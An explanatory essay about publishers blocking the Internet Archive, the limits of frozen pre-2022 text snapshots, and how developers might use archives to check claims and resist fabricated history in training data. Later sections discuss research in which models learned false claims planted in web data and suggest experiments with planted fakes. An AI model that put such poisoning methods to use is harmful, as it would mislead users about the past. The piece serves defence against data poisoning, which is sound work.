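News publishers have started blocking the Internet Archive from saving their pages because they fear AI companies will train on the archived copies. The New York Times has had what the Wayback Machine's director calls a "hard block" since late 2025, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. By April 2026, 241 news sites in nine countries were blocking at least one of the Archive's crawlers. Many belong to USA Today Co., the largest newspaper publisher in the United States. In June, Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) cited a higher count for American local news alone.

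Publishers also have a financial motive to block the Internet Archive. *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive* (2026) points out that they want to sell their back catalogues to AI companies, which have less reason to pay if they can get the same articles from an archive for free. The digital rights group EFF replies that archived copies are often the only reliable record of how a story first appeared, since publishers sometimes edit or remove articles without saying so.

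Blocking the Archive's crawler doesn't delete existing captures, so it does little harm to a snapshot that ends in 2021. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that the Guardian allows the crawler but has its articles filtered out of the Wayback Machine's public interface. This makes it harder for ordinary readers to check anything against those articles.

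The greater loss from blocking the Archive will come later, when people need to check claims about the past. If a website claims in 2030 that a local paper reported a certain event in 2026, and the paper was blocking the Archive in 2026, there may be no independent copy to confirm or refute the claim. Local events are the easiest to fabricate because they already have fewer records than national ones.

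### What a frozen collection gets wrong

A snapshot preserves old errors. A copy of the Chinese Wikipedia from December 2021 would contain Zhemao's invented silver mine and Tatar uprisings, because the novelist who exposed them didn't publish his findings until June 2022. A developer who chose the end of 2021 as a cut-off to avoid AI fakes would therefore include one of the largest known hoaxes without the correction.

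Archives also preserve official lies. A library that kept the Soviet press of 1957 would have no honest account of the Kyshtym nuclear disaster, because the authorities concealed it. Historians can use such newspapers as evidence of what the state wanted people to believe, but a model trained to predict text won't necessarily treat them that way. Cargnelutti and colleagues also warn that the books in their dataset reflect the racism and colonial attitudes of their time.

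Langlais and colleagues built a classifier to filter harmful language out of old public domain texts so that models wouldn't reproduce it. That is sensible for a chatbot, but such a filter could also remove slaveholders' letters or antisemitic newspapers, which historians need as evidence of persecution.

Coverage is also very uneven. English accounts for 44% of the tokens in Harvard's collection, German for 17% and French for 14%. The collection includes more than 250 languages, but many have only a tiny share. A model trained on it, or a fact-checker who searched it, would have far more evidence about a strike in Pennsylvania than about one in Bengal.

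Any strict cut-off date excludes newly scanned records, recent historical research, and old government files that archivists have only recently opened.

A frozen corpus also becomes outdated as a source of general knowledge. A model trained only on text from before 2022 would have no information about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine or any research published since. The library collections are small compared with current training sets. Langlais and colleagues note that recent models of known training size used 14 to 36 trillion tokens, so all of their corpus would supply only 6% to 14% of that. Old web crawls contain much more text, but of lower quality.

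Few developers would accept these drawbacks in a general assistant. A model such as Talkie, which is trained only on old text, is useful mainly for research.

### Checking new claims against a snapshot

A developer can keep an old snapshot fixed as a reference while training the model on newer text.

The simplest check is to compare versions of the same page. The Internet Archive describes an article that originally presented death as a way out of debt. Someone later replaced that passage without adding a note or changing the date on the page, and the earlier captures revealed the edit.

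Searching for the earliest record of a story can also expose it as an invention. Scalawag's editor used this kind of evidence against the legend of Solomon Fairfax, a supposed avenger of the 1850s, because no trace of it appeared online before September 2025. A real avenger would probably have appeared in older books or newspapers.

How much an empty search means depends on how complete the snapshot is. If *g* is the share of genuine events of a certain kind that appear in it, and invented ones never do, then

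odds that a missing event is invented = odds before the search / (1 − *g*)

Suppose one in ten of the strikes described on new web pages is invented. If the snapshot covers 90% of genuine strikes, failing to find a strike there raises the chance that it is invented from 10% to 53%. If the snapshot covers only 10% of genuine strikes, the chance rises to 11%. A rule that rejected every event missing from the archive would therefore reject mostly genuine events from the places and languages the archive covers worst.

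Finding an event in the snapshot is stronger evidence, but only against recent fabrication. Zhemao's silver mine would pass the check.

### Mixing old and new data in training

A developer could instead include the snapshot in the training data and give it extra weight. The theoretical work on model collapse supports keeping real data when synthetic data accumulate, but it is about whether performance declines over generations of models. It doesn't show what proportion of old text would stop a model from learning a false date.

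The frequency formula suggests that the overall proportion is the wrong thing to measure. In the example of the 1891 strike, 20 genuine documents compete with 200 fakes that all say 1894. Suppose that 15 of the genuine ones are in the snapshot and the developer repeats the snapshot *w* times. The false year's share is then

200 / (200 + 5 + 15*w*)

With no repetition this is 91%. With seven copies, the limit for the best web pages in Dolma 3, it is still 65%. The developer would need more than 13 copies to make the true year more likely than the false one. If the snapshot didn't mention the strike, repeating it would never help, even if old text made up 90% of the corpus.

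Experiments by Slocum and colleagues support the same conclusion. They mixed ordinary web pages into the training data, but the model still learned the false claims, presumably because few of those pages addressed them.

The order of training could also matter. Churina and colleagues found that a concentrated set of passages could displace facts a model had learned earlier. A developer might therefore save archival documents about disputed or poorly documented events for the last stage of pretraining. Researchers could test this by planting the same fakes in several small corpora and varying only the amount, subject and position of the archival text.

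An archive's staff could also freeze it in stages, putting each year's additions in a new hash tree with its own timestamp and leaving the older trees untouched. A Polish newspaper from 1890 that became downloadable in 2026 would enter the archive with a 2026 timestamp and a statement from the library that holds the paper original. The evidence for its age would be the library's statement and the physical copy, which someone could examine.
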